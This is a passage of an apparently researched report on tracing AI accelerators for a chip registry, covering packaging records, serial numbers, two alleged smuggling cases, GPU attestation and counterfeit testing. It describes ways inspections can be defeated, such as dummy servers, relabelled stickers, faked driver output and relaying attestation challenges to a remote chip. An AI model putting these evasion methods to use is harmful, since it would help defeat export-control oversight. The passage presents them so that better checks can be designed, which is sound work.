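- Without the packaging house's records, TSMC's list of dies and NVIDIA's list of products are both intact, but nothing connects them. NVIDIA could repair this by reading the ECIDs of working accelerators, though not of dead ones.
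- Without TSMC's records, a registry could still list finished accelerators, but nobody could compare the list with the number of dies that the foundry made.
- Without NVIDIA's records, an outsider might know how every package was built, but not which product or serial number it became.

Packaging records could help a registry most when compared with the foundry's output. If a packaging house receives 10,000 good compute dies and ships 4,800 accelerators with two dies each, it has accounted for 9,600 dies. If it reports another 250 as broken, 150 are missing, enough for 75 accelerators that appear on no list. Wafer test records alone would not reveal this, because all 10,000 dies passed. The scrap figure is the weak point because a dishonest employee could log good dies as broken, so an auditor would want to see the broken ones.

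### Why chip companies wanted these records

The first reason for keeping these records was to improve yield, the share of dies that become working products. When chips pass wafer test but fail after packaging, engineers can trace the cause only if they can match each die's wafer test results to its results after packaging.

The other long-standing reason to track each die is to limit recalls. A company that tracks its products only by lot has to recall the whole lot when a few devices turn out to be faulty. UTAC explains that with records for each die, a manufacturer can find which other devices went through the same machine in the same period and where it shipped them.

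Car makers pushed hardest for traceability through packaging. Sattu cites a report that they paid about $40 billion a year in warranty claims, and a European car maker's estimate that chips caused nearly 4% of warranty costs. Together these suggest chip failures cost the industry about $1.6 billion a year. Car makers generally want a report on the cause of a failure in less than ten days. They also want old records, so Amkor keeps traceability data for at least 15 years for car customers but only 5 years for commercial products. AI accelerators would presumably count as commercial. If the firms that packaged NVIDIA's H100 follow the same schedule, they could delete the records of the earliest units, from 2022, in 2027, so anyone who wanted those records for a registry would have to request them soon.

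Silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong result without signalling an error, gives data centre operators a newer reason to want traceable chips. An operator who finds one such chip will want to check others from the same wafer or lot. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA says this is why large data centre operators such as Meta and Amazon's cloud division are willing to pay for traceable chips. Harrison adds "rightly or wrongly", and knowing where a chip came from doesn't by itself explain why it miscalculates. But buyers of AI accelerators are now asking for detailed manufacturing records for their own reasons, which should make it easier for a government to ask for them too.

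### Why packaging houses were slow

SEMI first published E142 in 2005, and some packaging houses are only now adopting it. Semiconductor Engineering attributes the delay to thin profit margins. The packaging house pays for the system, while most of the benefit goes to its customers. The factory must also handle much more data. Siemens warns that tracking single devices instead of lots or wafers multiplies the number of transactions in a factory's software by several orders of magnitude.

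This objection is much weaker for AI accelerators than for small chips. A 25-wafer lot holds about 1,575 H100-sized dies, but around 1.75 million dies measuring one millimetre on each side. One extra record per die is a trivial expense for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but may not be for one that sells for a few cents.

Customers seem to be changing the packaging houses' minds. Huntley told Semiconductor Engineering that companies were losing business because they didn't comply with E142, and that it was "shocking" how long adoption had taken. Huntley's employer sells E142 software and so has an interest in promoting the standard, but others in the article give similar accounts. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, a test equipment maker, recalled that a previous employer resisted giving customers readable chip IDs because it worried about sharing data, and gave in only when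 it could no longer sell its product without them.

There appear to be no public figures for the share of packaging houses or chips that E142 or T23 covers. Besi's *Strip Mapping E142 on Esec Die Bonder*, a product page for a machine that produces transfer maps, calls E142 well known and widespread, whereas PDF Solutions' *AssemblyOps Datasheet 2026* (2026) says factory teams still rely on tracking by lot or by ECID. Both could be true if many machines support the standard but few factories use it fully. John Carulli of Advantest, a test equipment maker, told Semiconductor Engineering that the top chip designers had used customised traceability systems for years. NVIDIA is probably among them, so its records may be better than the industry average.

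### What is standard, and SEMI's Phase 0

SEMI has standards for the marks on wafers, strips and devices, the maps that connect them, and the minimum functions of a device ID. But companies decide how to build their databases, what to put in a manufacturing report and who may see it. Semiconductor Engineering notes that most existing systems are customised and can't usually share data along the whole supply chain. Critical Manufacturing even has its own modified version of the E142 format.

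SEMI is now trying to close these gaps through a project called Phase 0. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the project aims to create an international framework for compatible chip IDs and company IDs, based on existing standards where possible. Its first task is only to agree on what traceability is for and find out what is missing. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Rekhi, 2025) reported that SEMI was working on the study and planned to present it at a workshop in October 2025. The US standards institute NIST held the workshop in January 2026 instead, and Grupen-Shemansky (2026) presented the work there in *SEMI Phase 0 Traceability Project*. SEMI had meanwhile published a separate standard, T26, for recording chips on a shared ledger (SEMI, 2025).

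Lightman and colleagues report that the workshop's group of data centre and chip companies wanted to agree within six months on a minimum set of data that would allow automated audits, and to test it within a year. Participants were willing to align their standards but reluctant to expose proprietary data, and they didn't agree on who should pay. In May 2026 NIST expected to start building a prototype within a couple of months, but hadn't decided whether it would cover the whole supply chain or only part of it. NIST will probably hold another workshop on the prototype in spring 2027.

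## Serial numbers on modules and servers

Once an accelerator leaves the factory, most people identify it by a serial number. Warranty claims and data centre inventories list the serial numbers of modules and servers, and an inspector visiting a warehouse usually compares the labels with a list from the seller. Few of these people could read an electronic chip ID (ECID). An AI chip registry would therefore probably start from serial numbers, and its accuracy would depend on how hard it is to separate each number from its hardware.

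### The identifiers on a finished server

In many AI servers, eight accelerator modules sit on a shared circuit board called a baseboard. The package, the module, the baseboard and the server all have their own numbers:

| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it is | How to read it | How easily it moves to another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package markings: part number, lot and date codes | Chip designer and packaging house | On the surface of the package | By eye, after removing the heat sink | Easy to sand off or copy |
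| Module serial number | NVIDIA or its contract manufacturer | On a label and in a small memory on the module | By eye or through the driver | Label: very easily. Stored copy: only with special tools |
| UUID and Per Device Identifier | NVIDIA | Inside the GPU, with no printed copy | Through the driver | Hard to change in the GPU, easy to fake in software |
| Baseboard serial number | NVIDIA or its contract manufacturer | On a label and usually in a memory on the board | By eye or through the server's management software | Label: very easily. Stored copy: with service tools |
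| Server serial number | Server maker | On a label and in a memory on the motherboard | By eye, or over a network | Easily, because service tools can rewrite it |
| Carton label | Server maker or shipper | On the box | By eye or with a barcode scanner | Anyone with a printer can replace it |

The package markings are the least useful to a registry because they normally describe a batch. A date code such as 2233 usually stands for the 33rd week of 2022, and thousands of packages can share it. Visual inspection can distinguish one package from the others only if it also has its own barcode.

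An inspector can compare the serial number on a module's label with the one that NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool displays. The tool's manual states that the two match, so if they differ, somebody has probably replaced the label or moved it from another module.

All the numbers that come through the driver can be faked, because the driver runs on the owner's computer. An owner who controls the operating system can install a program that looks like nvidia-smi and prints the numbers the inspector expects. This takes some skill, but much less than altering a chip.

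The server's serial number has a similar problem. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that runs whenever the machine has power, even if the main processors are off. It can report the server's serial number over a network, which is convenient for an operator with thousands of machines, but the number it reports is a stored record that can be edited. Supermicro, one of the larger makers of AI servers, includes commands for changing it in its management tools because technicians need them after a repair.

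### What repairs do to the records

When a technician replaces a failed module, the server keeps its serial number, but its build record still lists the accelerator that was removed.

The failed module's own record can also become inaccurate. If the repair centre keeps the circuit board and solders on a new package, the module comes back with its old serial number but a different chip, and the chip's ECID does not match the one the factory recorded for that serial number.

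A replacement motherboard doesn't contain the server's serial number. HPE instructs technicians to re-enter the number after they replace the board, and Dell's servers can restore it from a backup. Both methods keep the customer's service contract attached to the right machine. Because the number carries over to the new board, it identifies the machine the maker agreed to support, and only indirectly the electronics in it.

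Errors like these accumulate. Assume, for illustration, that 3% of modules need replacement each year. The chance that an eight-module server still has all its original modules is then 0.97⁸, or 78%, after one year and 0.97²⁴, or 48%, after three years. By then, about half of the build records would be wrong unless somebody had updated them.

A mismatch between a server and its build record could be a sign of smuggling, but the owner can always say that a technician swapped the part. Without a log of repairs, an investigator cannot easily disprove that explanation.

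The manufacturer's returns database is a partial remedy, because it is one of the few places where a module's serial number is recorded again after the sale. However, it will contain few smuggled modules. After prosecutors announced the charges described below, NVIDIA told the trade magazine CRN that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). The owner of a smuggled server therefore has good reason to have it repaired elsewhere, and NVIDIA will not learn about the swapped parts.

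### The Supermicro-linked case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the indictment does not name it. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court documents, reports that the company has acknowledged its connection to the three and that its chief executive says they deceived the company too.

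The prosecutors' allegations have not yet been tested at trial. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers with restricted NVIDIA accelerators as if for its own use. It also alleges that the servers often went from the United States to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1, after which a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

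Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The press release doesn't claim that all of them went to China, but it reports that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

CRN quotes the indictment as ranking Company-1 eleventh among Supermicro's most profitable customers in one quarter of fiscal 2024, with revenue of about $99.7 million. Purchases on this scale drew attention inside Supermicro, where the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that the indictment accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

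EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the auditors saw dummies. The Department of Justice describes these as non-working physical replicas and puts their number in the thousands. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly organised a team on site to set up the dummies. According to the indictment, as reported by EconoTimes, one auditor was away and staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

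In December 2025 the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, did its own inspection. Prosecutors say some of the same dummies were there. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. (Heat softens the glue, so a sticker comes off in one piece.) EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

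The published accounts don't explain the new stickers, but they would make sense if the officer had a list of serial numbers to look for. The Department of Justice describes the relabelling as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was convinced.

Sun is the only one of the three to have admitted any wrongdoing. He pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes gives 12 November as the date of the plea agreement. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The three counts that prosecutors announced in March did not include obstruction.

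The plea therefore establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy to export servers illegally, but it is less clear how many of the details it establishes. AsiaOne attributes the dummy servers and the false statements to the indictment, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, does the same for the hair dryer, so Sun has not necessarily confessed to each of these. The plea also proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, or Chang, who has not appeared in court. Sun's agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, so more details may come out under oath.

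### Relabelled accelerators in the Houston case

Unlike the alleged dummy servers, the accelerators that agents found in an investigation that led to charges in Houston were real, but their labels were fake. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes what an undercover colleague saw in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. Two men were covering the NVIDIA product codes on baseboards with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently a made-up brand. One of them said this was for "export purposes". The cartons also had new serial numbers and QR codes, and labels that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

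Export filings from a shipping company the network used also described goods as adapters, so a customs officer comparing such a box with its papers would have found that they matched.

Agents detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 baseboards with eight H200 accelerators each. Their list includes 23 NVIDIA baseboards whose part and model were unknown "due to label modifications". The stored numbers would probably have identified these baseboards, but an agent would have had to install each one in a compatible server to read its numbers.

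Fox's statement supports a conspiracy charge against Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company, and its contents are allegations. False labels may carry risks for smugglers too. When a contact asked for fake labels on a different batch of GPUs, Yuan allegedly objected that they could cause problems. A witness who worked for Yuan's company says that he removed the NVIDIA labels and left the GPUs unlabeled.

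### What switching the servers on would have shown

If the replicas in the Supermicro-linked case were as prosecutors describe them, an inspector could have exposed them by plugging one in and trying to turn it on, without reading a chip's identity.

Inspectors may have practical reasons not to do this. New servers often wait in boxes until a data centre is ready for them, and a warehouse can't run thousands at once. If the 2,107 servers had each held eight H200s, which use up to 700 watts each, the accelerators alone would have needed almost 12 megawatts at full load. But an inspector only has to start a few machines, one after another, and an idle accelerator uses a fraction of its maximum power.

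The number of servers an inspector must test depends on how many are fake. If all 2,107 were replicas, testing one would be enough. If a tenth were, the chance that a random sample of n servers contains no replica would be about 0.9ⁿ, so testing 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 21 were replicas, meaning the smuggler had diverted just 1% of the servers, the inspector would have to unpack and test about 280 for the same chance.

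The inspector has to choose the sample at random, because a host who can steer inspectors towards a particular pallet needs only a few working servers to pass.

If inspectors began to switch servers on, smugglers would presumably move to the next cheapest trick, a working replica. This could be an old server with a few low-end graphics cards and software that reports eight H200s with the right serial numbers. An inspector could detect a simple version by starting the machine from a trusted drive with a clean copy of the driver, or by running a calculation that only a fast accelerator can finish in time. The speed test is hard to fake locally, but it would show only that the server contains some H200s, which the owner could have already shown to another inspector under different serial numbers.

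An ECID would identify the particular die if NVIDIA let inspectors read it, but an owner can copy that number too. To rule out copying, the inspector needs a challenge whose response the owner can't prepare in advance.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's signed answer to such a question. It relies on two mathematically related keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. The public key can be given to anyone and is enough to check a signature, but not to make one.

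NVIDIA has offered attestation for its data centre GPUs since the H100. It developed the feature for confidential computing, in which a customer who rents a GPU wants proof that it is genuine before sending it private data. In outline, a check has these steps:

1. During manufacturing, the maker gives the chip its private key and issues a device certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
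2. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the random number, along with measurements of the firmware it is running.
4. The chip's reply goes back to the inspector's computer with the device certificate.
5. The computer uses the maker's public key to check the certificate, and the chip's public key to check the signature. It also checks that the maker hasn't revoked the certificate.

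Unlike a serial number, which an owner can copy once and show forever, a signature is valid for only one random number. Recording old signatures is useless if that number has 256 bits, because each recording has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being the right answer to a new check.

A registry could store each chip's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, beside the serial numbers of its module and server. Checking the keys would also reveal some of the repairs described above. If a workshop solders a new package onto an old module, the serial number stays the same but the key changes. If a module is moved to another server, its key moves with it, and the next check of either server would reveal the move.

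Attestation is also harder for a "friendly" auditor to subvert than a manual count, which depends on the auditor to record it truthfully. If a government computer supplies the random numbers and checks the replies, the auditor in the warehouse can't fake a successful result. In the Supermicro-linked case, 2,107 servers with eight accelerators each should have been able to produce 16,856 different valid signatures, and non-working replicas would have produced none. This assumes the accelerators were H100s or later models, as all those named in the indictment are. The A100 boards in the New Jersey warehouse could not have used NVIDIA's service.

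### What a signed answer leaves out

A valid signature proves that someone has access to the right chip, but not that the chip is in the room. A smuggler could put an empty shell in a Malaysian warehouse and connect it to the internet. The shell would forward the inspector's random number to the real accelerator in China and return the accelerator's signature, so every check in the list above would succeed.

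An inspector on site can prevent this by disconnecting the server from all networks, making sure it has no hidden radio link, and connecting a trusted computer directly. The trusted computer also has to send the random numbers to the accelerators itself, because the owner's software could otherwise pass off one accelerator's reply as another server's. A remote check is harder to protect, and some proposals would add a way to verify the chip's location.

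Attestation also fails if someone extracts a chip's private key, because anything with a copy of the key can then answer as the chip. Extracting a key is difficult laboratory work, and each chip has a different key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. A theft of keys from the factory would be much more serious, since it could affect a whole production run at once.

Even a perfectly secure chip can respond to an attestation request only when it has power. A chip that doesn't respond may be awaiting installation, broken, or on its way back to the manufacturer, or it may be running in Shenzhen on a network that blocks the inspector's messages. Attestation can't distinguish between these cases, and it doesn't record where a chip goes after someone switches it off.

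The usual answer to this is a reporting deadline. If owners had to produce a signature from every chip once a month, for example, a diverted chip would show up as a missed report within weeks. But many missed reports would have innocent causes. If 1% of those 16,856 accelerators were out of service at any time, the owner would have to explain about 170 missed reports each month. An inspector could ask to see the broken modules, but a module that can't start can't produce a signature, so the inspector would again have to rely on its label.

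## Tests and markers that tell genuine chips from counterfeits

Most chips hold no secret key that could prove their identity to an inspector. Buyers who doubt such a chip's paperwork can send it to a test laboratory, which looks for physical signs of counterfeiting. The US military often has this problem because it keeps aircraft and missiles in service long after manufacturers stop making their chips, and then has to buy some spares from brokers. A registry of AI chips could use the same methods to keep fakes off its list and to examine accelerators that won't switch on.

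### Sixteen undercover purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, checked how easily a buyer could end up with fakes. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how its investigators invented a company, complete with employees and a website, and joined two internet platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. (A third platform turned them down.) They asked for new parts in original packaging and bought from vendors with the lowest prices. Each of the 16 purchases was a batch of chips under one part number:

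- Seven batches were of rare or obsolete parts.
- Five had real part numbers, but the investigators asked for date codes later than the last date of manufacture.
- Four had part numbers that no manufacturer had ever used.

All 16 batches came from vendors in China, and none was legitimate. The four with invented part numbers needed no testing. GAO sent the other 12 to an independent laboratory, SMT Corp., which judged all of them "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. The individual tests were less unanimous:

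| Test | What the laboratory looks for | Batches tested | Batches failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, wrong colours, poor markings | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscope | Traces of sanding on the surface | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package | Wrong or inconsistent dies | 12 | 9 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the pins | 12 | 6 |
| Ordinary solvents | Markings or coatings that come off | 6 | 4 |
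| Stronger solvent | Coatings that resist ordinary solvents | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray imaging | Wrong die size or wiring | 12 | 3 |
| Dimensions | Package outside its specified size | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | Pins that don't take solder properly | 12 | 1 |

GAO warns against using its sample to estimate how common counterfeits are. Its investigators chose low-priced offers for hard-to-find parts, which are among the riskiest chip purchases.

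### What each inspection step catches

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering association, now guide anti-counterfeiting work. *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) is for independent distributors, which sell parts without the maker's authorisation. It covers how they choose suppliers, limit the risk of passing on counterfeits and report any they find. AS6171, first issued in 2016, is for test laboratories and applies once a buyer has decided to use parts whose chain of custody is unknown. *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017) notes that AS6171 requires several tests that AS6081 did not.

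*SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), an overview by the chair of the responsible committee, explains how a laboratory chooses which tests to run. The laboratory scores the risk from the supplier, the part and the product that will use the part, then assigns the job to one of five tiers. If the risk is unknown, the default for complex chips is a set of ten tests for moderate risk.

Inspectors first check the paperwork, including any earlier problem reports, which can quickly expose a counterfeit. Two of GAO's batches of memory chips had date codes from 2006 and 2007, but the manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003. Document checks miss counterfeits that have a plausible date code or come with genuine papers from another lot.

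Next, the laboratory looks at every part in the batch, then examines a sample more closely. Recycled and re-marked parts tend to fail this inspection, because pulling a chip off an old board scratches it and sanding off its label changes the surface. Solvents can remove the coating that hides an old marking. In one of GAO's batches, the stronger solvent uncovered a different manufacturer's name and part number. But solvents also take the markings off some genuine parts, so a laboratory can't use them on every part.

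X-ray fluorescence measures which elements a part contains. Military specifications require at least 3% lead in the pins of some parts GAO bought, but the pins in six batches contained no lead. X-ray imaging shows the die and its wiring through the closed package. According to SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022), the laboratory should compare the image with a known-good example or, if it has none, with other parts in the batch. This comparison exposes a missing or substituted die and some clones, but not a genuine die with a false speed grade on its label.

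The laboratory has to open the package with corrosive chemicals or a cutting tool to read the markings on the die. This is a strong test for substituted dies, and it found a competitor's chips in one of GAO's batches. It also destroys the part, so the laboratory opens only a few and assumes the rest are like them. Three of GAO's batches passed this test because the fraud was on the outside of the package and the dies showed nothing suspicious.

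Electrical tests are the best way to catch rejected parts and slow parts labeled as fast ones. They range from simple voltage and current measurements to burn-in, which runs a part under stress to provoke early failures. SMT's results for GAO include no electrical tests. A used part that still works may pass these tests. A tampered part may also pass, because a hidden malicious circuit has to survive all the usual manufacturing tests, as Azarian points out. AS6171 did not yet cover tampered parts in 2022, although the committee was working on methods for them.

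An overproduced part can be physically identical to a legitimate one, so it may pass every test in the sequence. Daniel DiMase of Aerocyonics, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, says such parts can pass as authentic because there is no standard identity for each chip.

### How often laboratories get it wrong

AS6171 lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, from ghost markings to broken wires inside the package. For moderate risk, the target is 65% confidence of detection. The chance of catching a counterfeit can be higher than this because counterfeits often have several defects. If a part has three defects and the laboratory has an independent 65% chance of finding each, it will miss all three about 4% of the time.

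Real laboratories may do worse. Foster (2022), from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US armed forces, summarises trials in which several laboratories tested the same components. False positive and false negative rates typically exceeded 10% and reached 64%. Results improved from year to year, apparently because the laboratories got feedback.

When most parts are genuine, even a test with a 10% error rate can flag more genuine parts than counterfeits. Suppose 10 of 1,000 batches are counterfeit. A laboratory that misclassifies 10% of each kind will catch 9 of the 10 counterfeits but also flag 99 of the 990 genuine batches. Only one in 12 flagged batches is counterfeit, so a registry that treated a failed test as proof of fraud would accuse many honest owners.

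Richman (2022) is more encouraging. In a blind study that ended in December 2020, laboratories following AS6171 examined five types of part, including clones. The laboratories reported substantially different defects from one another, but Richman concludes that the tests find re-marked, recycled and cloned parts if the laboratory follows the standard. Visual inspection worked particularly well, as it had for GAO. The two accounts are compatible if laboratories often reach the right verdict for different reasons, but the evidence is thin. Azarian says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work.

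The other limit is the time and expense of testing, which Guin and colleagues wrote in 2013 made the full suite hard to use. Auburn University's *CVAT* tool chooses the combination of AS6171 tests that covers the most defects within a given budget of money and time. An inspector who doubts an accelerator would do better to ask for a signed attestation than to open the package, and would need a laboratory only for modules that no longer work or are too old to sign.

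### Plant DNA on military chips

A marker is a hard-to-reproduce feature added to the genuine part. The inspector checks for that feature instead of searching for defects.

The Defense Logistics Agency chose plant DNA to mark genuine chips. Applied DNA Sciences prepared DNA with a distinctive sequence, which a manufacturer could put on a chip's surface and a laboratory could later identify. Reece (2012), in *DLA, industry fight counterfeits with DNA technology*, reports on a six-month pilot with the chip maker Altera. Federal News Network reports that the pilot covered 20,000 chips and that, according to an Applied DNA vice president, all the original parts were authenticated. The agency called it a limited demonstration that the marks could survive the heat of production. The pilot didn't test whether a counterfeiter could copy a mark or move it to another chip.

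The Defense Logistics Agency nevertheless made DNA marking compulsory for the microcircuits it bought. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected, warning that the technology could create a false sense of security, would cost manufacturers millions of dollars and would make a whole industry's security depend on one company (SIA, 2012). For a while, the agency allowed no exceptions, even for original manufacturers (*Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking*).

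Critics in Electronics360's *Point Counterpoint Two Views on DNA Marking* claimed that the rule backfired. By their figures, the agency had bought 90% of its semiconductors from authorised sources before the rule, and more than 90% from unauthorised ones afterwards. These figures come from opponents of the rule, but a shift in that direction is plausible, because a manufacturer with plenty of other customers could decline to mark its chips, whereas a broker who depended on military orders would comply.

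Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components* reports that from 15 December 2014 the agency stopped requiring marked chips from suppliers, and that its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, would mark them all instead. The agency expected to mark about 85,000 chips a year. A mark from Columbus is evidence only that the agency received the chip and from whom, whereas a manufacturer's mark is evidence of where the chip was made. A fake that passed the laboratory's tests would also get a mark.

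Applied DNA Sciences, the company behind the marker, left DNA tagging in February 2025, according to its *APDN Sharpens Strategic Focus* (2025). Securing Industry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* reports that sales had never really taken off. The exit seems to justify the industry's worry about relying on one company. In April 2026 the agency published *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026), a request for information about new or alternative ways to trace a chip to its vendor once it is out of its packaging.

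### SHIELD, a chip inside the chip

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried a more ambitious marker. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes SHIELD, a programme to develop a "dielet", an authentication chip small enough to hide in another chip's package. The dielet is 0.1 millimetres square, about the width of a hair, and DARPA wanted it to hold up to 100,000 transistors and run on less than 50 microwatts.

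Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, present a version from the research institute SRI International. A check works roughly like this:

1. During wafer test, the manufacturer writes a 64-bit ID and a 256-bit secret key into the dielet, and enrols it with a server.
2. Later, an inspector holds a reader against the package. The reader's radio signal powers the dielet, which needs no battery.
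3. The dielet sends its ID, and the server replies with a challenge.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its key.
5. The server checks the answer. The whole exchange takes one or two seconds.

The dielet also has sensors that react to light or heat, so a later check can reveal an attempt to open the package. It is fragile by design, which makes it hard to move to another chip without breaking it.

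Unlike NVIDIA's attestation, this scheme needs a server that holds a copy of every secret key. A thief who copied the server's keys could imitate every enrolled dielet.

Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) gives the target price of a dielet as one cent. Serge Leef, the programme's manager, told AFCEA in *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that a dielet cost less than that, while existing security devices started at 25 cents. The difference matters for cheap chips, but for a million accelerators the totals would be $10,000 and $250,000, both trivial sums.

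SHIELD's technology worked, at least in demonstrations. Kane and colleagues show a dielet embedded in the package of a programmable chip from Xilinx, and Leef said that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, meaning that a prototype works in realistic conditions. Leef was then looking for companies to adopt it and mentioned a large defence contractor as a possible user. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, which means that the research has ended but doesn't show whether anyone adopted the technology.

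Dielets are attractive for a registry because they can be read while the accelerator around them is switched off or broken, which is when attestation fails. However, the radio reader has to be very close, and metal blocks radio, so the dielet would have to be placed where a heat sink or cold plate doesn't cover it.

### Lookup services and repeated queries

Many hardware makers let customers enter a serial number on a website, often to check a warranty. The site looks up the number in the maker's records and returns its status, perhaps with the model and date of sale. The buyer can compare these details with the product.

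This catches invented numbers if valid ones are hard to guess. If a maker numbers its modules in sequence, a counterfeiter who has seen one number can add 1 to get another. If a million valid numbers are chosen at random from all 64-bit numbers, a guess has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of being valid.

Copying a valid number is easier than guessing one. A counterfeiter can photograph one genuine label and print it 99 times, and each buyer who checks the number will be told it is valid. The maker is more likely to notice the duplicates because it sees all the queries. If each of the 100 owners has a 5% chance of checking, there is a 96% chance that at least two will, and the maker may then see the same number checked in Frankfurt and Singapore within an hour.

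A more careful counterfeiter copies each number only once. The chance that the owners of the original and the copy both check it is then 0.25%. Repeated queries can also be legitimate, since a reseller and a customer may both look up the same module. Even when a number is obviously duplicated, somebody has to examine the modules to tell which is the original.

The query log could also help a registry detect smuggling. People who buy smuggled accelerators have good reason to worry about fakes, so some may look up the serial numbers. A query from Shenzhen about a module whose registered owner is in Malaysia would be worth following up. Cautious buyers can hide their location by connecting through another country, so a lack of such queries is only weak evidence that chips haven't been smuggled.

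### Sensors that measure past use

A recycled chip sold as new can pass a lookup and even an attestation, because both the chip and its identity are genuine. Transistors slow down slightly with use, and a sensor on the chip can measure this.

The usual sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of simple circuits that a signal runs around continuously. As the transistors age, each lap takes longer and the oscillator's frequency drops. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes a design with two oscillators, one that runs all the time and one that rarely runs. On a new chip they should have nearly the same frequency, so a gap is a sign of past use. However, small manufacturing differences between the oscillators can look like wear or hide it.

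Reported accuracy is still good. *Silicon Dating* (2020) cites work in which such sensors were more than 99% accurate within a month of moderate use. With self-calibration, the sensor in *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015) reliably detected one day of use, and detected 15 minutes of use with an error below 5%. That paper compares circuits using a predictive model of transistor behaviour, so its figures may be optimistic for real chips.

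The bigger problem is adoption. *Silicon Dating* reported that no known system included such sensors, and nobody can add one to an existing chip. If accelerator makers did build them in, a registry could use them to check owners' claims about usage as well as to catch recycled parts. For example, a sensor showing a year of heavy use would cast doubt on an owner's claim that 500 accelerators had sat in boxes since delivery.

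### What a pass establishes

Passing a laboratory test means that the parts examined showed none of the defects the laboratory looked for, and passing a marker check means that the marker is present and genuine. Both are evidence that a part matches its label. The standard's definition of a counterfeit, quoted in ANSI's *What Is AS6081*, covers only parts that someone misrepresents as genuine. A smuggled H200 is genuine, so it falls outside the definition and would pass every test described here.

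Counterfeits could still make a registry seriously inaccurate. Suppose an owner reports 200 worn-out accelerators as scrapped, but a recycler cleans them, gives them new serial numbers and sells them as new. If the buyer registers the new numbers, the registry gains 200 entries for chips it already lists as destroyed, with no link to whoever failed to destroy them. If the old entries were still active, the registry would count each chip twice.

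Re-marked accelerators are worse because they can hide the diversion of genuine ones. An owner could send 200 H100s abroad and leave older A100s with H100 labels in the racks for inspectors to count. An inspector could detect the swap without a laboratory, since an A100 can't produce an H100's signature.

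## United States defence rules on counterfeit electronic parts

The US Defense Department requires many of its suppliers to keep records of where their chips came from and to test chips whose history they can't establish. These requirements are contract terms, so they bind only companies that sell to the department, directly or through another firm. An AI chip registry would also have to make private companies trace chips, so its designers could learn from how these terms work and how much companies record under them.

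### The Senate inquiry and section 818

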